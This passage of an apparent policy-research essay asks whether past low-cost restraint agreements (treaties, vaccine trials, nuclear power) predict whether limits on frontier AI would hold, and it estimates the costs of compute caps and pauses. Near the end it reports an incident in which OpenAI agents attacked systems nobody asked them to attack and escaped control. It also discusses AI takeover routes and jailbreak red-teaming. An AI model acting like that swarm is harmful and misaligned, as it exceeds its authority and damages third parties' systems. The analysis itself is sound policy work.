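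In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease instead of waiting for them to catch it naturally. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports an estimate that such trials would have brought Covid-19 vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. British researchers infected the first volunteers about a year into the pandemic, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

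AI Impacts thinks incentives explain much of the delay. An ethics board will be blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not for deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented. But the restraint was never complete. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes these trials as now standard in testing vaccines for malaria, dengue and yellow fever. They were essential to developing R21, a malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization has endorsed.

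### Who would have received the money?

The totals in the table are *social value*, the combined benefit to everyone. A company or government is tempted by *capturable value*, the part it would receive itself. AI Impacts considers this difference the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

The difference is extreme for vaccine trials. By the estimate above, each month saved gains 720,000 years of life, worth $72 billion to society if a year of life is worth $100,000. Suppose a company will sell $36 billion of vaccine whether it finishes this month or next. At 5 percent annual interest, being paid a month sooner is worth about $150 million to the company, or 1/480 of the social value. The company might also win sales from slower rivals, but it would risk its reputation if a volunteer died.

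A similar gap can stop a nuclear plant from being built. Suppose a plant would bring society $1 billion a year, with $200 million from cheaper electricity and $800 million from better health because a coal plant closes. Safety rules add $300 million a year to its costs. Society would still be $700 million a year better off, but a power company that receives only the $200 million would lose $100 million a year, so it doesn't build the plant and has no temptation to resist.

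AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would be worth tens of billions of dollars a year or more to a single large country. If one country gained $30 billion and paid $10 billion to do the spraying, its net gain would be $20 billion, or 2 percent of a worldwide benefit of $1 trillion. That return would still give the country a reason to act alone. But other countries might blame it for every drought and flood that followed, and a one-in-ten chance of a dispute costing $200 billion would cancel the gain. Most of the benefit is also decades away, so the absence of spraying so far is weak evidence of restraint. It is harder to attribute the opposition to small, cheap experiments to low value.

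Capturable value depends on who is deciding. Governments fund many things to improve public health, so a government had a much stronger reason than a drug company to want early vaccine trials. Nuclear power is probably the best evidence of the three because governments and voters made the main decisions, and their own countries got more expensive electricity and dirtier air as a result. However, many voters believed that reactors were more dangerous than the alternatives, so they didn't think they were giving up much.

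These countries also had little to fear from others that went ahead. Italy lost no security when France built reactors, and it could get electricity from other sources.

### How a ban can make a technology look less valuable

Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. If the cost of a power plant falls by 20 percent each time the total number built doubles, a plant costs about 26 percent of the original price after six doublings. If opponents stop construction after two doublings, the cost stays at 64 percent, almost two and a half times as high. Someone looking at the technology years later may conclude that it was never worth much, although it is expensive partly because of the ban.

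AI Impacts argues that this happened to nuclear power. Costs fell in the usual way until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of plants. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the high cost discouraged more construction. Geoengineering had a similar problem, because its opponents objected that nobody had shown it to be safe but also opposed the experiments that might have done so.

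The Montreal Protocol became cheaper to comply with because it encouraged companies to invent substitutes. A ban can also become easier to keep when the banned technology stops improving, but only as long as nobody is improving it elsewhere. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much limits on deployment would slow dangerous AI, since developers may be able to make progress with very little deployment.

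## Can the record show that low cost is why these agreements lasted?

The Antarctic and space treaties cost their parties little and have lasted for decades, but they may have lasted for another reason. To show that they lasted because they cost little, we would need to find that costlier but otherwise similar agreements tended to end sooner. That is hard because governments chose which treaties to sign, and the treaties differ in many ways besides cost. The table sorts the main cases by a rough rating of what the parties thought they were giving up when they joined.

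| Agreement | Cost as judged at signature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Low | In force and broadly kept |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Low | In force and broadly kept |
| SALT I limits on offensive missiles, 1972 | Low | Expired after five years |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Low at the time, uncertain later | The leading space powers never joined |
| Krill limit near the Antarctic Peninsula, 2009 | Low | Kept until it lapsed in 2024 |
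| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Low for the United States, higher for Europe and poorer countries | In force and much stricter |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | In force, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Low for most members, substantial for Finland and Poland | In force, but five members left |
| Fur seal convention, 1911 | Moderate, offset by payments | Ended after 30 years |
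| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Uncertain, a possible military advantage | Ended after nearly 30 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Substantial, a whole class of missiles | Ended after 31 years |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | High | Ended after about 14 years |
| Separate ballast tanks on new oil tankers, 1978 | High for shipowners | Almost complete compliance |

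Low cost clearly wasn't enough. The Moon Agreement asked almost nothing of anyone in 1979 and still failed to attract the countries that mattered. (The end of the SALT I limits is weaker evidence, since both sides meant them to be temporary.)

High cost didn't mean a quick end either. Three of the costlier agreements lasted about thirty years each, so all three count as lasting if the threshold is 25 years, and none do if it is 40. Whether costly agreements last therefore depends partly on how long we need them to.

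The most costly agreements are probably missing from the table because nobody signed them. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013) describes how Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed at Reykjavik in October 1986 to halve their long-range nuclear weapons within five years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine research on its planned missile defences to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the whole package collapsed. A list of treaties omits this episode, although it is a good example of cost preventing restraint.

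### Was it cheap, or does it only look cheap now?

Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the dangerous weapons states built but forget those they considered and dropped. When a government gave up a promising technology because of its risks, later observers may conclude that it was never viable, because otherwise the government would have raced to build it. Maas's examples include radiological "death dust", which three countries abandoned, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. If he is right, some restraint that now looks like a small sacrifice was a large one at the time.

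To check this, we need valuations written before anyone knew the outcome. These can be biased, because officials who want a treaty approved have a reason to play down what their country would give up, and armed services that want a bigger budget have a reason to exaggerate it. Private documents by the people who would have borne the loss are the most trustworthy.

American officials privately doubted the value of an Antarctic claim and of orbital bombs before governments signed the Antarctic and space treaties, so the judgment that the United States gave up little isn't a product of hindsight. But nearly all of this evidence is American, so hindsight may still affect our view of what the Soviet Union gave up.

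Maas accepts that some governments dropped a technology because they thought it wouldn't work or would cost too much. In other cases the cause was bureaucratic infighting or political instability. So the long list of abandoned projects doesn't show how often states gave up something they valued. Someone would have to check the archives for each project.

Hindsight can also make a failed agreement look costlier than it seemed at the time. In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) compares the ceasefire arrangements for Kosovo in 1999, Georgia in 2008 and eastern Ukraine in 2015. All three had outside monitors and a demilitarised area, and all involved a rivalry between Russia and the West, yet only the Ukrainian one failed. Lippert suggests that Russia may have seen any loss of influence in Ukraine as a threat to its core security. That is plausible, but people believe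 it largely because Russia invaded in 2022. Russian assessments from 2015 would be much better evidence.

### When restraint lowers its own cost

Restraint can reduce the value of the thing restrained, as it did with CFCs and nuclear power. In an example from Maas that involved no ban, early computer hardware and funding favoured symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and this may have delayed neural networks by decades. For much of that time, an observer could easily have concluded that neural networks had little value.

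Measuring an agreement's cost only at the end of the period studied can create a false link between low cost and survival. Suppose two agreements each ban an activity worth $100 million a year to each party. While a ban lasts, nobody invests in the activity, and its value falls by 10 percent a year. One agreement ends after three years because of an election that had nothing to do with its cost. The other is still in force after twenty. If an analyst measures cost by the activity's value at the end of each period, the agreement that failed will appear to cost each party $73 million a year, and the one that survived $12 million. Across many such pairs, cheap agreements would seem to last longer, even though cost had no effect on how long any of them lasted.

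Measuring cost at signature, as the table does, removes most of this error. Some may remain, because companies can start adapting while governments are still negotiating, as CFC makers probably did from 1986.

Restraint can also make the restricted activity more valuable. Protection increased the number of fur seals about sixfold, which gave poachers more to catch. An extra battleship matters more when every navy has agreed to keep only a few. Someone who judged how much the parties were giving up when they signed those agreements would have underestimated the later temptation to break them.

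### Other reasons the treaties might have lasted

Good relations between governments could explain both low cost and survival. Dodge (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that arms control becomes possible when hostility has already eased, a point the strategist Colin Gray also made. Friendlier governments have less use for weapons aimed at each other, so they lose less by giving them up. They are also more likely to keep their agreements. Low-cost treaties would then last longer even if low cost did nothing to preserve them. But good relations can't be the whole explanation, since the superpowers signed the Antarctic and space treaties during the Cold War.

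The Antarctic Treaty may also have lasted because inspection was safe. It carried little risk of exposing military secrets, the danger that Coe and Vaynman stress in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). But that was because states weren't doing much of military importance in Antarctica, which is also why they gave up little by joining the treaty. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate.

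Other candidates are a small number of states able to break the rule, trade penalties, and a leading power that wanted the rule.

| Agreement | Few states able to break it | Breaches easy to see | Trade penalties | Leading power in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Yes, at first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | Yes, at first | Partly | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
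| Fur seal convention | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Battleships only | No | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | No | Yes |
| Landmine ban | No | Partly | No | No |

The Antarctic, space and ozone treaties all had a leading power behind them and at least some of the other advantages, so we can't tell from their survival how much low cost contributed. The fur seal convention had all four advantages and lasted through a large rise in the number of seals to poach, which suggests that such features can hold a moderately costly agreement together. The naval treaty is better evidence for the importance of cost. Only five navies took part, their battleships were hard to hide and two leading powers wanted the limits, but the treaty still ended when Japan wanted a larger fleet. The Soviet breach of the germ weapons ban doesn't help to decide between the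 explanations, because the Soviet Union valued the weapons highly and nobody could inspect its laboratories, and either fact might have been enough to cause the breach.

Comparing members of the same treaty avoids much of this difficulty, because they share the same text, inspections and penalties. The landmine ban is the clearest example. Five members bordering Russia or Belarus left in 2025 or 2026, while none of the roughly 150 members elsewhere did. But the five coordinated their withdrawals closely, so the withdrawals are closer to one decision than to five independent ones.

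We can also follow one party over time. The United States kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for nearly thirty years and left when it wanted missile defences. Finke notes that in 2001 President George W. Bush complained that the treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed, so the United States had less reason to fear Moscow's response. We can't tell whether this or the greater gain from leaving mattered more.

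### What the statistics say about cost

Several studies count treaty exits or compare how long agreements last, but they don't measure what each party gave up. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counts 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5 percent) had lost a member this way. For any three of those treaties picked at random, the chance that none had lost a member was about 90 percent. Older treaties have had more time to lose members, but even among those concluded from 1945 to 1949, 86 percent never had. The fact that no state has left the Antarctic Treaty therefore needs no special explanation.

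States also leave agreements for reasons that have little to do with the burden of complying. Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that some leave to gain bargaining power or because a newer treaty replaces the old one. The European Union at first demanded that applicant countries drop their investment treaties with the United States. A count of exits combines these cases with those in which a government found the rules too burdensome.

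Bang-Jensen identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*. States left security treaties less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. This seems to count against the view that agreements last because states give up little by keeping them, since states have most to lose in security. But they may be more careful about which security treaties they sign, and some stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. Bang-Jensen also finds that states are more likely to leave treaties that have precise rules or delegate powers to an international body. Such treaties are harder to evade, so this mildly supports the view that demanding agreements are harder to keep, although a precise rule may still require little of a state.

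Lippert studied 22 European agreements on conventional forces since the First World War and judged 13 fully successful, five partly successful and four failures. The study doesn't measure cost, but it records whether an agreement limited a country's forces as a whole. Such limits usually require a state to give up more than a promise to keep troops off an island does. Of the 13 agreements without such limits, 10 fully succeeded, compared with 3 of the 9 that had them. If the limits made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in twenty.

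That fits the cost objection, and some of the successes look a lot like Antarctica. States agreed to demilitarise the Åland Islands in the Baltic and Spitsbergen in the Arctic, places they may not have needed themselves but didn't want a rival to use. But national limits also differ from local ones in ways other than cost. New weapons and changing alliances can upset a balance between whole armies, even if every state complies. Lippert also judges success partly by whether the parties later went to war, and those wars may have had other causes.

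Nelson's results are evidence against the low-cost explanation. Among 35 arms control agreements, states were less likely to withdraw from broad ones with many inspections and exchanges of information than from narrow ones. But only three agreements were in the broadest group, and the study dates from 2013. States have since abandoned the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. Nelson had attributed the conventional forces treaty's durability to its intrusive inspections.

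Some agreements may even last longer because they were costly to make. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* finds that American treaties, which need the Senate's consent, outlast executive agreements, which don't. It attributes this to the political cost of getting approval. A president willing to bear that cost is probably more committed to the agreement. But this is a cost of joining, and the cost objection concerns what a state gives up afterwards.

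Negotiators also add safeguards where they expect trouble, which can hide the effect of cost. Helfer's review describes a study of 142 randomly chosen treaties by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, which found that treaties tended to require longer notice of withdrawal when members would be tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues describe a similar pattern in European integration, where governments gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish breaches as they took on deeper commitments. If high-cost agreements get stronger safeguards and then last as long as low-cost ones, that doesn't show that cost is irrelevant.

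A treaty's survival can also hide its failure for some members. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers exits from 1815 to 2014, finds that one member's departure generally doesn't end an organisation. A better test of the cost objection, which none of these studies attempts, would follow individual governments. It would start from a random sample of negotiations, including failed ones, and use documents from the time to estimate what each government expected to give up.

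### What we can infer about a costly agreement

Suppose we did have such a record. In an invented example, 16 of 20 low-cost agreements lasted, and 2 of 5 high-cost ones did. Altogether, 18 of 25 lasted, or 72 percent. Someone who gives a new high-cost agreement a 72 percent chance of lasting is relying mostly on low-cost cases.

Two of the five costly agreements lasted, or 40 percent, but five cases can't support a precise forecast. If we start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely (a *uniform prior*), these cases give a 95 percent chance that the true rate is between roughly 12 and 78 percent. The same method gives a range of 58 to 92 percent for low-cost agreements, and about a 96 percent chance that costly agreements last less often than low-cost ones. The record would be fairly good evidence that cost matters, but poor evidence of how much.

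Now suppose there were no costly cases. If we set aside the 20 low-cost ones as irrelevant, we would be left with the uniform prior, which has an average of 50 percent and a 95 percent range from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. We would lose our evidence that the agreement would last without gaining any that it would fail. To predict failure, we would need other support, such as the three costly agreements that failed in the first version of the example, or a good theory of why cost makes states defect.

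The low-cost cases may still be useful evidence. If we count each of them as a fifth of a costly case, they contribute 3.2 successes out of 4. Adding the 2 out of 5 from the costly group gives 5.2 out of 9, or about 58 percent. The one-fifth weight is a judgement about how similar the two groups are. That weight should be higher if the same governments and inspectors would be involved, and lower if breaking the new agreement could bring a kind of advantage that breaking the old ones could not.

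## How much would restraint on frontier AI cost those who accept it?

How useful the low-cost agreements are as a guide to AI depends on how much an AI agreement would cost. Most of the main proposals would let people keep using existing models, so they would give up only part of AI's value. The size of that part varies enormously between proposals.

### From a voluntary accord to a ban

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. No company has to give up a model, so the accord costs them little more than the audits.

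Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a law that would require somewhat more. He worries about *recursive self-improvement*, in which companies use each AI model to build a better one, faster and faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. It could still sell the model in the meantime.

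A waiting period would probably delay AI progress by a few months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's forecasting model for the estimate in their title, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

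Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the news. One morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect the wait to be ruinous. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a far higher level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

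MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, goes much further. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication), and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that inspections might expose sensitive information.

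| Proposal | What it would stop | What could continue | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | Everything | None |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Using a new model at once to improve the next | Sales, and research with older models | Two to five months |
| Cap on training compute | Training runs above the cap | Smaller runs and better algorithms | Depends on the cap |
| MIRI draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Existing models and specialised AI | Possibly decades |

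### Why a cap slows progress without stopping it

A cap on training compute would limit the number of operations a company may use to train one model. Those who accept it would give up more than they would with a short wait, but less than with a ban. Finke points out that models would keep improving even if governments set the cap below what companies commonly use now, because algorithms and data would keep getting better.

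The cap might slow AI progress by more than half. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If companies without a cap would also use four times as much compute each year, the combined effect would equal a twelvefold increase in compute every year. Under a fixed cap, only the threefold gain from efficiency would remain, so developers would need about two years and three months to make the progress they would otherwise have made in one year. Five years under the cap would bring a little over two years' worth of progress.

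The level of the cap matters just as much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A cap at 10²⁶ would therefore have restricted Anthropic very little. Under a cap at 10²⁴, developers could not even repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times that much. If training efficiency tripled each year, developers held to 10²⁴ would need a little over four years to match what 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve today, or two years if it grew tenfold each year.

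Governments could keep lowering the cap to cancel out these gains. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes an initial cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which governments would review at least once a year. To hold capability steady against threefold yearly gains, they would have to cut the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP within five years. A training run that small would fall below the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft. People would also have to give up more from the start under Miotti's treaty, because it bans them from using any system above the cap, including existing ones such as DeepSeek-R1.

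A cap on single training runs also leaves companies free to use as much compute as they like for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, halving research compute slows software progress by 27 percent, and cutting it by 90 percent slows progress by about 65 percent. Lifland prefers caps on research compute to rules that block a model only once it reaches a dangerous level.

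OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees advantages in this but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

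### How a cap might end

None of the eight sets of treaties in Finke's survey specifies a test for when its purpose has been achieved. The treaties mainly set out how a member may leave. For AI, Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

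A fixed term makes restraint easier to accept, because a government knows roughly how much it is giving up. But Finke warns that companies confident of the end date would spend the time preparing for it. They could save up better algorithms and data, then use them all at once. If efficiency tripled every year, a given amount of compute would do as much after five years as 243 times that amount does today. Companies would recover part of what they lost during the delay, but the sudden jump in capability could be dangerous.

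### What AI spending tells us about the cost

Restraint would probably hurt AI companies' share prices more than their current sales. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Most of that revenue comes from models the companies could keep selling under MIRI's draft, or under a cap that covered only new training. The Associated Press reported that investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading that November. That valuation partly reflects profits that investors expect from models nobody has built yet.

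Investment is even larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American data centres will require $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its railway boom. Five large companies will probably invest over $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in.

These sums are investments that companies make in the hope of a return, so they don't measure the cost of restraint. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $41 billion. If an agreement stopped a company from building one, its loss would be the value of what the centre would have produced minus the $41 billion, which could be negative. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) suggests that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify a $1 trillion bet on AI. If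 it doesn't, restraint would save investors money.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the boom has added to the American economy. Building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent when the rise in share prices is included. The effect is small because the model treats about three quarters of the extra investment as imported. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, but there would be no recession. In an economy of about $34 trillion, output would be roughly $170 billion lower in the first year and $250 billion lower in the second.

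A deep agreement could do more harm than this if it caused a wider panic. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, expect Americans to cut their spending substantially if the S&P 500 share index falls by 25 to 50 percent. But companies need data centres to run existing models as well as train new ones, so an agreement wouldn't end all construction.

### A five-year delay under two forecasts

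The larger cost would be the growth that better AI might have brought, and nobody knows how much that is. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on productivity growth appear small so far. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites productivity growth of 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, excluding the effect of working people and machines harder. But we can infer little from this about the effects of AI that could do most jobs.

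In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add roughly 1 percent to American GDP over ten years, one of the lowest estimates. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5 percent of the economy's tasks in that time, and that the savings on each would be modest. Models have improved a great deal since, so his figure now looks too low, but it is useful as a lower bound.

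At the other extreme, Amodei has said AI might bring sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, according to the investor site Longport. Growth that fast requires AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, including research that improves AI. A company could then add workers by buying more chips.

Economists who doubt that AI will bring explosive growth usually point to bottlenecks. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of clinical trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the drug still takes 6.4 years. For explosive growth, AI would also have to speed up the trials and the building of factories and power plants.

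To show how much the forecast matters, the table adds up the output lost over five years under each one, without discounting. It assumes that the American economy would grow by 2 percent a year without further help from AI. The modest forecast adds 0.1 percentage points to that rate, and the explosive one raises it to 15 percent.

| Effect of the agreement | Modest forecast | Explosive forecast |
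|---|---|---|
| Delays the extra growth by four months | $0.06 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Halves the extra growth for five years | $0.3 trillion | $45 trillion |
| Prevents all the extra growth for five years | $0.5 trillion | $83 trillion |

A four-month wait under the explosive forecast costs almost twenty times as much as a five-year halt under the modest one. Two governments that believe different forecasts could therefore agree on a treaty's text and still disagree widely about how much they were giving up.

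In the explosive-growth case, the economy could still grow at 15 percent once the halt ended, so it would reach each level of output a little over four years late. The figures for this case assume that AI causes no catastrophe in the meantime.

GDP also misses some of the most important losses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If those cures would save five million lives a year, a five-year delay would lead to 25 million more deaths. An agreement that exempted medical AI might prevent some of these deaths, depending on how much the cures required general-purpose models.

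### What would a lead be worth to a government?

Governments may care less about growth than about what a rival could do with better AI. Cyberattacks are the most immediate example. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could not control its swarm, but an armed force that could control one would value the ability to do such damage.

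Codebreaking is another. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

An intelligence agency would highly value being the only one that knew of such weaknesses. But two companies found them separately, and both plan to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. The advantage may not last long against targets that switch quickly, but it could last much longer against slower ones, or for messages the agency has already recorded, if the weaknesses make them readable.

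Some people expect AI to give one country a *decisive lead*, meaning enough power to overcome all its rivals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country" of AI geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He says the best counterargument is that these geniuses would have no bodies, and replies that they could take over existing robots, design new ones or pay people to act for them. That is a reasonable answer for sabotage or persuasion, but less so for war, because the AIs would still need time to build weapons factories. A rival with nuclear-armed submarines could also still retaliate, unless AI found a way to locate or disable them.

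How much a country gives up by accepting restraint depends largely on how fast AI improves. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. If capability doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 1.5 times as capable as its rival; if it doubles every month, the leader is 128 times as capable. A slowdown therefore makes a lead of any given length less valuable, so the leader has less to gain from it and the follower has less to fear.

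An agreement would burden the United States and China unequally. The United States would give up its current lead, while China would give up the chance to catch up or overtake it. If China's leaders expect to stay behind, however, they would lose little and would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence. The United States is therefore likely to want something in return, or to accept the loss only if it considers superintelligence very dangerous.

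Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Semafor reports that he also wants to limit China's access to advanced chips. In his September essay, he says that coordinated pacing could provide "an extra year or two" without the United States losing its lead. With a seven-month lead, the United States could slow down by four months and stay ahead, but it could slow down by two years only if China slowed down too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

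### Who would receive the gains?

Shareholders have gained the most from AI so far. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Longport reports that Amodei thinks the largest AI companies could one day earn $3 trillion a year and be worth $30 trillion. He also predicts that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Many workers in those jobs would gain from a delay, at least at first.

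Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, disputes the idea that only the very rich will benefit from AI. He compares AI with the internet, which brought large gains to ordinary households through online shopping and fast connections. The comparison is fair for AI that helps people with their work but less convincing for AI that replaces them, since people without wages can't buy much, however low the prices.

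In the cases that AI Impacts collected, companies often held back because most of the benefit would have gone to other people. The revenue and share prices of AI companies suggest that they can keep a larger share. Governments would also gain, through taxes. If they collected a quarter of the $83 trillion in the explosive forecast, a five-year halt would cost them about $21 trillion. If they believed that forecast, they would have a stronger financial reason to let AI go ahead than governments have had for almost any earlier technology.

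Most countries have no leading AI company, so they have less to lose from a halt, but those that make chips and other data-centre equipment would lose orders. Some draft agreements offer benefits to countries that join. Miotti's treaty would commit members to share the gains from safe AI worldwide, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to computing facilities. Nobody has worked out how large these side payments would have to be.

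### Could anything replace more capable AI?

Existing models are the most obvious substitute for better ones. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, so companies could gain a lot by making better use of the models already available. If the modest forecast is right, those models could probably supply most of the growth it predicts, and a ban on better ones would cost very little.

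Specialised systems could supply some of the rest. MIRI's draft exempts self-driving cars and other AI built for a particular use. A model that predicts protein shapes can help find drugs without being able to write software or plan a cyberattack. But the forecast of explosive growth depends on AI that can do almost any intellectual job, and a collection of specialised systems can't fully replace that.

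The best substitute would be an AI system just as capable but much safer. The comparison with CFCs is discouraging, because chemists in 1987 already knew which kinds of molecule might work. Finke describes plans for AI with mathematical proofs of safety, but says many developers treat this as unachievable. Practical tests are not much more reassuring. In one, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When anyone could try, several people did within five days.

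A limit on frontier AI might encourage companies to invest in safer designs, as the Montreal Protocol did with substitutes for CFCs. That would work only if they expected to be able to sell the results. A compute cap with clear conditions for relaxing it gives them much more reason to expect that than an indefinite ban does.

Military advantage is harder to replace. A better existing model can't give a country a lead if its rivals have the same one. The country can instead have confidence that its rivals aren't building anything stronger, but that confidence depends on inspection.

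### What happens as AI gets cheaper

Better algorithms make restraint harder to maintain over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $400,000 in five years, even if chips get no cheaper. Many more companies and governments could then afford to break the rules, and inspectors would have to find much smaller projects.

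MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, mainly because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. The draft bans anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to be less than one chip after three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Restricting research adds to the cost of the agreement, but it makes the temptation to break it grow more slowly.

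*backslashN's Shortform*, a 2026 comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's low compute figures are bad news for any agreement that relies on tracking large clusters of chips. Another user replied that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models but perhaps not the strongest ones. Anthropic now wants regulation to start at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the level it once supported.

The proposals also face a trade-off between preserving AI's benefits and reducing the temptation to defect. MIRI's draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can keep using existing models, which preserves much of AI's present value. But a country that left the agreement could use those chips to start training a stronger model almost immediately. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give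 other countries time to respond. However, dismantling them would also deprive everyone of most of the AI they already use.

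## Does the size of the AI payoff put it outside these precedents?

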